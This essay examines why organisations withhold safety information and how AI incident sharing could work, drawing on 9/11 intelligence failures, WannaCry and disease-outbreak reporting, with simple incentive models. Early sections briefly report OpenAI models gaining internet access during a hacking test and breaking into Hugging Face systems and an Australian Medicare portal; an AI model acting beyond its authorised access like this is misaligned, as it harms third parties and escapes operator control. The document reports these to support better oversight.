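# Why Organisations Withhold Safety Information, and How AI Incident Sharing Could Work

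## What incident sharing is and why an organisation may stay silent

AI incident sharing means telling others about harm that an AI system has caused or nearly caused, or about a dangerous ability found in testing, so that they can guard against the same danger. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have long had arrangements for this. AI has few, and most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from journalists. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue to which volunteers contribute, and 9,218 in the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Both rely mainly on news articles and, the researchers think, capture only a fraction of the harm.

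### Who holds the information, and what it is

Three kinds of organisation hold much of the rest. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Evaluators, who work outside the developer's product teams, test models for dangerous abilities or conduct. Some evaluators belong to governments and others are private. OpenAI (2026) named two private evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, as outside assessors of how its models had behaved in a July 2026 security incident. Governments also receive reports and can warn the agencies and companies at risk.

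An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, several OpenAI models gained access to the internet during an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models' unauthorised actions are enough to make this an incident, whether or not they caused harm.

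A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI assistant tidying a hospital's files might mark current patient records for deletion, and a clerk might notice before they are deleted.

A dangerous-capability finding is evidence, usually from testing, that a model can do something that would enable serious harm, whether or not harm has occurred. For example, a test before release might show that a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. A rule that requires reporting only after an event would not require an organisation to disclose this finding, because nothing has happened yet.

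Other writers define these terms differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, and they found one earlier work that used "incident" for worrying test results. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD's definition and the European Union's AI Act cover only harm that has actually happened. The choice of definition can greatly affect how much information is collected. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Whether AI has a similar ratio is unknown, but if it does, a system that collects only harmful events will miss most of the warnings.

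### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which six large developers exchange safety information. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one.

Information sharing takes place among peers, continuously and in several directions. It is generally voluntary and depends on trust. For example, one developer might tell its rivals about a new method that criminals are using to misuse models. Incident reporting runs one way, from an organisation to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition, and usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the event and repairing the damage, often within hours. A company can be very good at response and still tell nobody, even when a competitor is running a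 system with the same fault.

The three can also interfere with each other. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with their peers if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. The Forum has an interest in keeping such duties narrow, because its members would be subject to them. Its warning is still plausible, because such a duty would make it more burdensome for companies to speak openly.

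### From event to prevention

Between an event and the prevention of the next one lie eight steps.

1. Detect the event. Automated monitors do not suffice: in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.
2. Recognise it as reportable. Staff have to see that an AI system played a part, and that the event is grave enough to meet the reporting threshold, the legal definition of what an organisation must report.
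3. Decide whether to tell anyone.
4. Notify. A notification is the first message that an event has occurred, and it goes out before anyone knows the causes. For severe incidents Wei and Heim suggest a prompt notice of this sort, which the organisation can amend as it investigates.
5. Route the message to someone who can use it. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at one contact point and forwards each to the right agency.
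6. Analyse what went wrong.
7. Pass the lesson on to others who run similar systems.
8. Act on it.

If each step on this path succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 43% of events would lead to prevention. Mengesha and colleagues describe similar losses between an AI failure and its appearance in a public database, with biases that multiply from stage to stage. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is more likely to reach the database than slow harm to people far from any newsroom.

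Withholding means knowing of a danger and choosing not to tell those who could act on it. It is a failure at step 3, but there are other ways to fail. One is incapacity, where an organisation lacks the means to detect an event or an authority lacks the staff to analyse it. A message can also go to the wrong place. OpenAI sent its notice of a model's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Or the right official may read the warning and do nothing. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

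A company may fail to report an incident because it never noticed it or because it decided to stay silent, and these failures need different remedies. Fining companies for silence doesn't help one that missed the incident, and making reports easier to submit won't persuade one that has decided not to report. An inspector who finds an unreported incident may be unable to tell whether the company hid it or missed it, so a company that hid it can claim it didn't notice.

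### The private calculation

Suppose an organisation has detected an event, understood it, and now has to decide. If it cares only about its own losses and gains, it reports when

L_r − b < q(L + P)

The left side is the net loss from reporting, where L_r is the organisation's loss if it reports and b is its own benefit, such as help with the repair or credit for candour. The right side is the expected loss from silence, where q is the chance that the silence is discovered, L is the loss if the event becomes known anyway, and P is the extra penalty for having hidden it.

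The formula comes from a result in the economics of law enforcement. In the model that Kaplow and Shavell (1994) present in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, a person who has done harm confesses if and only if r ≤ ps, where r is the sanction for those who confess, p the chance of being examined and s the sanction for those caught by an examination. They also showed that leniency towards those who confess need not encourage harm. If the authority sets r equal to ps, a wrongdoer expects the same sanction as before, so deterrence is unchanged, and the authority saves the expense of examining those who confess.

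For an AI developer, much of L_r is outside any authority's control. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), which models firms deciding whether to disclose security information, includes staff hours, damage to reputation, lost business partners and a lower share price among the losses. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the fear of exposing intellectual property. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how firms suppress investigation findings that could be used as evidence of negligence, as already happens in cyber insurance. Once an event is public, the losses can be large, regardless of who disclosed it. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) reported that the incident was costing OpenAI millions less than three weeks after the company's first notice.

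To illustrate the inequality with invented numbers, suppose L_r and L are both 10, b is 1, q is 0.2 and P is 20. The units do not matter; they could be millions of dollars. Reporting costs 9 and silence has an expected cost of 6, so the organisation stays silent. Each of the other rows in the table changes only one of these numbers.

| Case | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
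|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6 | Silence |
| Discovery likelier (q = 0.4) | 9 | 0.4 × (10 + 20) = 12 | Reporting |
| Heavier penalty for hiding (P = 40) | 9 | 0.2 × (10 + 40) = 10 | Reporting |
| Smaller loss for reporters (L_r = 5) | 5 − 1 = 4 | 6 | Reporting |

Reporting becomes less costly than silence if q rises above 0.3, P rises above 35, or L_r falls below 7. Smaller changes can be enough in combination. For example, with L_r at 8 and q at 0.25, reporting costs 7 and silence costs 7.5. Outside investigators can raise q, and legislators can raise P. A safe harbour, which is a legal promise to spare those who report in a set way some penalty or liability, can lower L_r.

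However, a larger penalty cannot always make up for a low chance of discovery. If that chance were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the penalty would have to exceed 440 to change the decision, but a fine cannot take more than the offender owns, a limit that Kaplow and Shavell include in their model. If hiding an incident carries no penalty and reporting it brings no benefit, an organisation that would lose the same amount whether it reported or was found out will stay silent unless discovery is certain.

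Neither side of the comparison includes the benefit to everyone else. If a warning would save other companies and the public 1,000, the organisation in the first row still compares 9 with 6 and stays silent. In the 2016 model of security sharing, a firm that receives another's information can spend less on its own defences, but the recipient keeps the saving.

Company filings offer some evidence of whose losses firms usually consider. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents with what the companies involved had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 951 incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk before or after the event. In 365 of these cases, the relevant passages named only the company as harmed, through fines, liability, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. The same was true for 245 of the 383 incidents where the risk concerned the safety of the AI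 system itself. Companies write these filings for investors, so this focus is expected and is weak evidence about their motives.

There is better evidence that companies respond to the costs they face. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari of US state data breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

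### Where the model falls short

The inequality treats the decision as a single choice between reporting and never reporting. But an organisation can put off reporting a week at a time, at little risk each week, and end up staying silent for a long time without planning to. It also has to estimate q and L, and may get them wrong. Reporting replaces an uncertain loss with a more predictable one, so a cautious company may report even when the expected loss from silence is somewhat lower.

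A company may also fail to detect an incident. It decides how hard to look for incidents, and reporting rules affect that decision. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, modelled firms that divide their security budget between detecting breaches and preventing them. In the model, firms with a duty to report spent too much on detection and too little on prevention, though some ways of enforcing the duty could shift spending back towards prevention.

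The largest simplification is to treat an organisation as a single decision-maker. An engineer may want to publish a fault so that others can fix it, while a lawyer at the same company may want no written record of it. Wei and Heim note that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals don't report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. In the last row of the table, the company would do better to report. But if the engineer who found the fault could lose a promotion by raising the alarm, and has nothing to lose by keeping quiet, the people who would weigh the company's interests may never hear of the event. Divided interests can also make an incident harder to keep secret, because each employee who knows about it might reveal it, which raises q.

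## Why intelligence agencies withhold information

Intelligence agencies exist to give warning, but they often withhold warnings from one another. The best-documented cases are American and date from before 11 September 2001, when members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. Afterwards, Congress, an independent commission and several inspectors general read the agencies' internal messages and questioned the people who had handled them. Their findings show what individual officials did with warnings, which the reporting inequality leaves out.

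### What officials knew before 11 September 2001

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote a memo to FBI headquarters and the bureau's New York office. He suspected that Osama bin Laden was sending students to American aviation colleges so that they could later attack civil aviation. He asked headquarters to discuss the theory with other intelligence agencies and to consider seeking visa records for people coming to study at such colleges.

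Headquarters did neither before the attacks. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), two headquarters analysts agreed that the memo belonged to the unit working on bin Laden, and on 7 August one of them closed the assignment in the computer system with a note that they would return to it. The analyst who kept the memo thought the evidence was thin and wanted to do some research before sending it to other agencies, but she never found the time. None of the supervisors on the memo's address list read it. An agent in New York read it but thought the theory was wrong and did not contact Phoenix.

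Little of this was deliberate withholding. The inspectors blamed heavy workloads, a shortage of analysts and the lack of any guidance on what to share. That summer the FBI had no strategic analyst assigned to bin Laden. Williams himself had marked the memo "routine" because he had a theory but no knowledge of a plot. The inspectors could not say that better handling would have uncovered the attacks.

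In the same inquiry, FBI analysts told the inspectors about a more deliberate case of withholding. They said they had proposed a report on signs that al-Qaeda was planning an attack, but a New York supervisor stopped it because prosecutors might have to disclose its contents in a court case. Companies reason similarly when they suppress investigation findings for fear of lawsuits.

The most serious failure to share information was between the CIA and the FBI. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member on his way to a meeting in Malaysia, held a US visa. In March its field offices reported that Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had been at the same meeting, had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not ask the State Department to put either man on its watchlist until late August 2001. Investigators found no proof that the CIA had told the FBI about the visa or the flight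 before that summer. Both men were on the aircraft that struck the Pentagon. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), 50 to 60 people had read at least one of the six relevant cables.

On 5 January 2000, an FBI officer on loan to the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI about the men's travel, but the CIA never sent it. Accounts differ on why. *Share and Share Alike* (Sales, 2010) relies on a journalist's history in which CIA staff told the officer, "This is not a matter for the FBI." The CIA Office of Inspector General thought the draft was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing. A desk officer noted on the draft that a deputy chief of the CIA's bin Laden unit wanted it held, but nobody involved could later remember why. The unit did share other information, sending out more than 1,000 reports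 between July 1999 and the attacks, most of them to the FBI.

The FBI had a further internal barrier, known as "the wall". A special court approved wiretaps for foreign intelligence under looser requirements than applied in criminal cases. The Justice Department feared that the court might refuse these wiretaps if criminal investigators seemed to be directing the intelligence investigations, so in 1995 it issued guidelines to keep intelligence officials and criminal investigators apart. The department acknowledged that some of the rules went beyond what the law required, and staff came to interpret them even more strictly. In August 2001, an FBI intelligence official accidentally copied an agent on the criminal side into an email about al-Mihdhar. When he asked for more information, she refused and told him to delete the email, and he replied that "someday somebody will die".

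### Penalties for sharing and none for silence

The 9/11 Commission, the independent body that investigated the attacks, found that officials risked criminal, civil or disciplinary sanctions for passing information to the wrong person, but that there were "no punishments for not sharing information" (*Unity of Effort in Sharing Information*, a section of its 2004 report). In the reporting inequality, P, the extra penalty for having hidden something, was zero. The commissioners also criticised the "need to know" rule, under which officials share a secret only with people who can show that they need it for their work. The rule works only if someone can tell in advance who those people will be, because people can't ask for a report they have never heard of.

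Sales, a law professor who had worked on information sharing at the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, wanted to explain why agencies still hoarded information after Congress had removed many of the legal barriers to sharing it. He compares agencies to firms with a very small group of customers, the president and his senior officials, who reward them partly with budgets but largely with prestige. He thinks agencies mainly seek influence over those customers and autonomy, meaning freedom to pursue their own priorities without interference. He deliberately leaves budgets off the list because agencies sometimes turn down larger ones if the money comes with duties they do not want. The FBI, for example, resisted taking on drug investigations for years.

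An agency can lose influence by sharing information, because the recipient may get the credit. If the FBI gives the CIA the information it needs to complete an analysis, the president hears the conclusion from the CIA. Sales treats influence as nearly zero-sum, since a president who listens more to one agency listens less to another. Suppose the CIA would gain 5 from the FBI's files and the FBI would gain 7 from the CIA's. Two companies in different markets would make that exchange because both would gain, but the CIA would refuse because it would fall 2 behind the FBI. The CIA also has to decide without knowing either number. It has not seen the FBI's files and cannot tell what its own would add to them, so if it is cautious it will assume that the FBI would gain more.

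An agency that shares information can also lose control of an operation. Sales imagines an employee of the US nuclear regulator who is spying for Russia. The FBI would want to prosecute him in public, while the CIA would want to leave him in place and use him to feed Russia false information. Whichever agency finds him first has a reason not to tell the other. In October 1942, the CIA's wartime predecessor broke into the Spanish embassy in Washington to copy a cipher tape. The FBI found out, and its agents arrived with sirens blaring to arrest the burglars.

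The incentives are even more lopsided for individual officials. An analyst whose shared report helps another agency may be thanked, but government pay scales leave little room for a reward. If the other agency leaks the report, or a foreign service steals it, the analyst who shared it gets the blame. An FBI supervisor in the 1990s called sharing a "career stopper". Officials can also go to prison for a year under the Trade Secrets Act for disclosing a company's confidential information without legal authority. It is often unclear who has that authority, so officials withhold some information they could legally share.

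Blame is much harder to assign for withholding information than for leaking it, because many people may have had the information. The CIA cables, for example, had 50 to 60 readers. Withholding information can still hurt an agency if it leads to disaster. After 2001, Congress placed a new Director of National Intelligence above the CIA, which lost standing and responsibilities. But Sales points out that everyone in an agency shares the harm from a reorganisation, while the person who approved the exchange bears the consequences of a leak.

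Sales calls some of his evidence anecdotal and his conclusions tentative, because so much remains classified. He suggests that before the attacks the CIA may have kept quiet about al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar for fear that the FBI would take over the case, but he has no document that shows this. The CIA Office of Inspector General blamed the failure to watchlist the two men on excessive workload, confusion over responsibility and bad management. Its inquiry criticised the agency's leadership, even though an internal inquiry might be expected to blame confusion rather than rivalry. It recommended that a board review the former director's performance, partly because he had not settled a long dispute with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

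Self-interest may also help explain the muddle. The CIA gained little when the State Department stopped a traveller at the border, so its managers had little reason to staff the watchlisting programme well. If so, Sales's theory explains this neglect better than it explains any deliberate decision to withhold information from the FBI.

Before the attacks, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator who had led a commission on government secrecy, made a related argument in *Secrecy* (1998). He described the government as a kind of market in which offices treat secrets as assets and give one up only in exchange for another. His main example was Venona, the US Army's programme to decode Soviet cables, which exposed Soviet spies in the 1940s. Moynihan concluded that the army had never told President Truman about it, though some historians dispute this.

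Moynihan's and Sales's explanations have different implications for reform. If offices trade secrets, as Moynihan argued, they will share with partners that have something to offer, and a local police force or small agency with nothing to trade will be told the least. In Sales's account, even an equal partner is dangerous because it is also a competitor. Moynihan also believed secrecy damages analysis, because outsiders cannot see the work to correct it. Sales, citing Moynihan among others, notes that several private firms using public sources predicted the end of the Soviet Union better than the agencies did with classified data.

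### Protecting sources and using secrets

Agencies withhold some information to protect their sources, which is a better justification than rivalry. A report on a planned attack may reveal that an agency has a spy in the group planning it or can read the group's messages. If the report leaks, the spy may be killed or the group may change its methods, and the agency loses all later warnings from that source. Sales accepts that agencies are sometimes right to withhold information for this reason.

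Outsiders cannot easily check an agency's claim that sharing information would expose its methods. Before 2001 the NSA stopped giving FBI investigators its intercepts of bin Laden's satellite telephone calls, apparently for this reason. The investigators' team planned to build its own antennae on Palau and Diego Garcia, and the NSA then handed the intercepts over. The NSA may have overstated the danger of sharing them, or it may have decided that a second, clumsier listening operation was more likely to alert al-Qaeda.

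The commissioners proposed to reduce the conflict by separating what an agency knows from how it knows it. In *Unity of Effort in Sharing Information* they recommended that whoever writes a report leave the source out from the start, so that as many people as possible can read some version of it. Readers who need more would have to ask for it, and the system would record who looked at what. This works well unless the content itself gives the source away, as an account of a meeting can when only three people attended.

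An agency may also keep information secret so that it can continue to use it. For example, an agency that knows of a flaw in widely used software can break into an adversary's computers, but only until the manufacturer fixes the flaw. An agency that reports the flaw gives up the value of continued use, so that value belongs on the left-hand side of the reporting inequality.

The NSA found such a flaw in Microsoft's Windows operating system and used it for more than five years, according to the Washington Post. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, and the group published the tool in April. In May attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked users out of their files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries,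 and hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

The victims had not installed a patch released two months earlier, so disclosing the flaw sooner would not have saved all of them. But it would have given them years instead of weeks to install the patch. The NSA gained most of the benefit from keeping the flaw secret, while the hospitals suffered much of the harm and had no say in the decision.

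The United States has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, meant to bring in those other interests. It existed before WannaCry, and the White House published its rules in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the manufacturer submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other participating agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to respond. If the agencies cannot settle a disagreement among themselves, it goes to a board whose members include the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security as well as the CIA and the Defense Department.

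Board members are supposed to consider how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much damage an attacker could do with it. They weigh these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. They also consider the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the manufacturer should normally hear about it within seven business days. If they keep it secret, they reconsider the decision every year.

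The board includes departments that would gain from disclosure, which the ordinary exchange of intelligence does not. But its individual decisions are secret, and its secretariat is run by the NSA, which has much to gain from secrecy. An agency may also be unable to disclose a flaw it acquired under a confidentiality agreement with a seller or foreign partner. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. Governments that test what AI models can do may face a similar choice between warning the public and exploiting what they find.

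### Attempts to make agencies share

After the attacks, Congress first removed prohibitions on sharing. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 took down the wall and let criminal investigators pass intelligence to other agencies. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 ordered agencies to share and gave the head of the new Department of Homeland Security the right to demand any agency's information about terrorist threats. But the Act set no penalty for refusing, and Sales writes that by 2010 the department had rarely if ever used this right.

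In 2004, President George W. Bush established the National Counterterrorism Center to combine what all agencies knew about terrorism, and Congress created a programme manager to promote sharing across the government. The manager could set policy but had no real power to investigate or punish. Sales thought presidential guidelines from 2005 were more promising because they directed agencies to count sharing in employees' annual reviews, which affected their careers.

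Agencies also negotiated exceptions. Foreign governments often supply intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on. In 2006, a working group of US agencies decided that agencies could accept such conditions. Sales interprets this as a pact between rival agencies not to ask for each other's foreign material. A more charitable reading is that they accepted the conditions because foreign governments would otherwise have sent less.

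Because orders to share had achieved little, Sales proposed several ways to reward sharing. Academics send their work to competitors because citations advance their careers, so agencies could promote analysts partly on how often analysts at other agencies cite them. The president could also refuse to read any report in his daily intelligence briefing unless its authors had first made it available to other agencies. One risk is that analysts who compete for attention tend to overstate their conclusions, as Sales notes when discussing the daily briefing.

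Compensating the agency that supplied the information is harder. Crediting it in a footnote is not enough, since intelligence reports already have footnotes and agencies still withhold information. Joint authorship would bring more credit, but not if ten agencies shared the authorship. Sales also considers letting agencies buy and sell reports for cash, but the buyer would have to name a price for a report it had not read, and the seller would not know how much the report was worth to the buyer.

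He also suggests giving the programme manager power to inspect withheld files and to cut the budgets of agencies that withhold information without good reason. Agencies could bring complaints against each other, but only about reports they know exist. Without the president's support, the manager would lose to any powerful agency that appealed to his superiors.

The attempted bombing of 25 December 2009 tested the reforms the government had already made. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines flight 253 as it approached Detroit, but his explosives failed to detonate properly. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about his son's extremism the month before. The agencies also had intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack and working with a Nigerian. Nobody connected these warnings in time to keep him off the aircraft.

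Within weeks, Sales called the case a failure of information sharing and attributed it in part to the agencies' rivalry over influence and territory. The White House review published in January 2010 found instead that analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could have seen the relevant reports but failed to connect them. The review is better evidence on this point, because Sales wrote before the facts were known and the reviewers had access to the files.

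Ordering agencies to share and giving them a central body had therefore helped to move the information, but the process then failed at the analysis stage. No one at the Center had clear responsibility for fully pursuing a lead like the father's warning, and the Center later set up teams to do this. The episode provides little evidence about citations or compensation, because the government had not adopted them. Both would encourage analysts to send reports out, but would not give anyone the time to read them.

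### Doubts about the diagnosis

Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote several books on intelligence, rejected part of the Commission's account soon after it appeared. He argued in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) that the Commission's report "identifies no current impediments to the flow of information" about Islamist terrorism among the agencies, and suggested that sharing might not be a problem. Sales, who quotes the passage, treats him as an exception to a broad consensus.

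Posner disagrees with the Commission less than he appears to. He thought the PATRIOT Act had already removed the artificial barriers to sharing, but in the same book he wrote that agencies hoard information because it is power. By 2006 he described the effort to improve sharing as "going nowhere". The Commission had also named impediments that still existed when it reported, including excessive classification and the lack of a penalty for not sharing information. Posner's doubt that better sharing would have prevented the attacks is better supported, since the CIA Office of Inspector General also found no "silver bullet" that would have let the agencies predict or prevent them.

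A related criticism is that more information does not lead to better decisions. Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that American officials had received many signs of the 1941 Japanese attack but lost them among irrelevant and misleading ones. The Phoenix memo supports her view. The analyst who set it aside was already dealing with several reported threats of imminent attack, and ten more agencies might have set it aside too if they had received it. The 9/11 Commission noted in *Foresight — and Hindsight*, another section of its report, that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never listed flight training among the signs to look for, so the warning system was not set up to pick out a report like Williams's.

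But the case of al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar is different because the FBI did not need to find a pattern. Two named men with known links to al-Qaeda were in the country, and looking for such people was part of the bureau's work. Sharing helps most when a warning is specific and a particular recipient can act on it. When a suspicion is vague, giving an analyst time to test it is better than circulating it widely.

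Some lawyers worry about what agencies would do with better access to information. Sales cites one scholar who called the effort to bring intelligence officers and criminal investigators together "overreaching", and another who wanted a judge to approve the sharing of grand jury evidence. Sales concedes that timid officials can be useful, since they are less likely to repeat abuses such as the FBI's wiretapping of Martin Luther King.

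Wider sharing suffered its worst setback in 2010, when Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 State Department cables from a classified network and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. The department had put its cables on that network as part of the effort to share more after 2001. Posner had already warned that a single central database of intelligence would be "like a ship without bulkheads". The State Department responded to the leak by cutting off the network's access to its cable database, which reduced sharing for people who had done nothing wrong. The leak also gave officials a new reason to think that caution was safer for their careers.

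Those who favour sharing can reply that the government had expanded it without the safeguards the Commission recommended. In 2004 the commissioners had asked for controls on access to each piece of data and a record of every search. The army gave a junior analyst in Iraq access to diplomatic cables from all over the world, and nothing stopped her from copying them in bulk. President Obama tried to add the missing safeguards in October 2011 with an order requiring agencies to watch for misuse of classified networks while continuing to share information. Such controls make a mass leak less likely, but someone still has to guess in advance who will need which file, and the commissioners had criticised the "need to know" rule for relying on that guess.

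## Why governments delay reporting disease outbreaks

A government that announces an outbreak of a dangerous disease may cost its country heavily in lost trade and tourism. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) puts Peru's losses in food sales and tourism at $790 million. That was far more than the epidemic cost the country in illness and lost work. Meanwhile, much of the benefit of an early report goes to countries the disease has not yet reached.

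### SARS and the rules of 2005

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. Chinese health staff were worried about it by mid-December, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparedness efforts for health threats*. On 27 November, a system that scans news media for signs of disease had already alerted the World Health Organization (WHO) to possible influenza in southern China. WHO asked the Chinese government for details, but the government dismissed the request, as Ge recounts in *Empowered by Information* (2025).

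WHO asked China again on 10 February 2003, after Hong Kong media reported an epidemic. The next day China's Health Ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths. It later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on 16 November, 87 days before the report. Later in February an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, including visitors from Toronto and Singapore. China did not let WHO teams into Guangdong until April. SARS reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* cites estimates that it cost the world economy $30 billion to $100 billion.

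Some of the delay in reporting SARS arose inside China. Yanzhong Huang's *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004) describes how investigators sent the provincial health bureau a "top secret" report on the disease in January 2003, but nobody authorised to open it was available for three days.

China had not broken any international duty to report SARS, because the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the subject, then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO also needed a country's consent before it could warn other members about an outbreak there. Member states had agreed in 1995 to revise the treaty but made little progress until SARS. They adopted the new version in May 2005, and it came into force on 15 June 2007.

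Under the 2005 regulations, each country must have a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. When officials learn of an unusual health event, they ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification.

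The 24-hour reporting deadline starts when officials finish assessing an event. Think Global Health, an online magazine, gives the deadline as 24 hours from detection, which would be stricter. Under the actual rule, a country can meet the deadline even if an outbreak spreads for months before anyone assesses it. National officials are supposed to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but that limit has no effect if a village clinic never sends a report.

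WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting an expert committee, and can recommend how other countries should respond. Countries may impose stricter measures than WHO recommends if they give a scientific justification. The regulations set no penalty for failing to notify WHO or for closing borders without good reason.

### What a country gains and loses by reporting

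Laxminarayan and Malani, an economist and a law professor, analysed this arrangement as a game. A country first decides how much to spend on looking for disease. If it detects an outbreak, it decides whether to report it. A report brings medical help from WHO, which makes it less likely that the outbreak will grow into an epidemic, but other countries impose restrictions immediately. If the country stays silent, it avoids those restrictions for now and runs a greater risk of an epidemic, which it could not hide. The country reports if

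S ≤ Δp × E

Here S is the country's loss from the restrictions that follow a report, Δp is how much WHO's help reduces the chance of an epidemic, and E is the country's loss if an epidemic happens. E includes later restrictions and the deaths of citizens, to the extent that the government cares about them. For a government, much of the danger of silence comes from the disease itself, whereas in the reporting inequality for organisations it came from being found out.

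Suppose reporting an outbreak would lead to trade and travel restrictions that cost a country 100, and an epidemic would cost it 400. If WHO's help would lower the chance of an epidemic from 50% to 30%, that help is worth 80 (20% of 400), which is less than the cost of the restrictions, so the country does not report. It would report if the restrictions cost less than 80 or if WHO offered enough additional help. A country with good hospitals has less reason to report because it gains less from WHO's help. A country that depends little on trade and tourism has less to lose from reporting.

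Restrictions can also come before any report. In 2005, for example, the United States banned poultry imports from countries where birds had avian flu, whether or not any people there had caught it. If other countries impose restrictions on mere suspicion with probability λ, the condition becomes

(1 − λ) × S ≤ Δp × E

If λ is 0.3 in the example above, the country expects to lose 30 even if it doesn't report. Reporting adds only 70 to that loss, which is less than the 80 that the help is worth, so the country now reports. Restrictions based on suspicion therefore encourage reporting, even though restrictions that follow a report discourage it.

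Restrictions also discourage countries from looking for disease. Finding an outbreak lets doctors contain it, but if a country intends to report what it finds, the restrictions reduce that benefit and it will spend less on surveillance. Suspicion from other countries has the opposite effect, because it makes reporting relatively less harmful to the country and so makes looking more worthwhile.

Donors cannot easily solve this by paying for surveillance. In the model, each dollar of outside funding generally replaces a dollar the country would have spent itself, unless the funding exceeds the country's entire surveillance budget. WHO could instead insist that its own doctors do the testing, so that it would learn of any outbreak they found. But a country that did not want to report would then have a reason to cut its own surveillance spending, since WHO cannot report an outbreak that nobody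 has found.

Laxminarayan and Malani prefer to rely on suspicion of countries that refuse inspection. They propose that WHO offer to check countries' negative test results, because a country can fake a negative result by testing healthy people. Suppose four countries have outbreak risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Other countries know only that the average is 25%, so they restrict trade with all four as if each had that risk. The two safest countries invite WHO in to show that they have no outbreak. The average risk of the remaining two is 35%, so the 30% country now gains from an inspection too. Only the 40% country is left, and other countries can infer its risk from its refusal.

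They also argue that false rumours can be useful, because they increase suspicion of countries that stay silent and give those countries a reason to let inspectors in. WHO's Western Pacific office checked 40 rumours of avian flu in early 2004 and found that 31 were false. But false rumours also cause countries with no outbreak to lose trade. WHO has too few staff to inspect widely, and governments may restrict imports to protect their own farmers, in which case a clean inspection would not help the exporter much.

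Laxminarayan and Malani did not test the model on data, but a later paper, *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tested whether incentives matter, using meningitis reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. In 1987 an outbreak associated with the pilgrimage to Mecca led to stricter vaccination requirements for pilgrims, and fewer countries reported meningitis afterwards. After a large epidemic in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting rose among countries that had not reported before. Both changes are in the direction the model predicts. Better laboratories or greater awareness after the epidemic may explain some of the later increase, but they would not explain the earlier fall.

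### How other countries react

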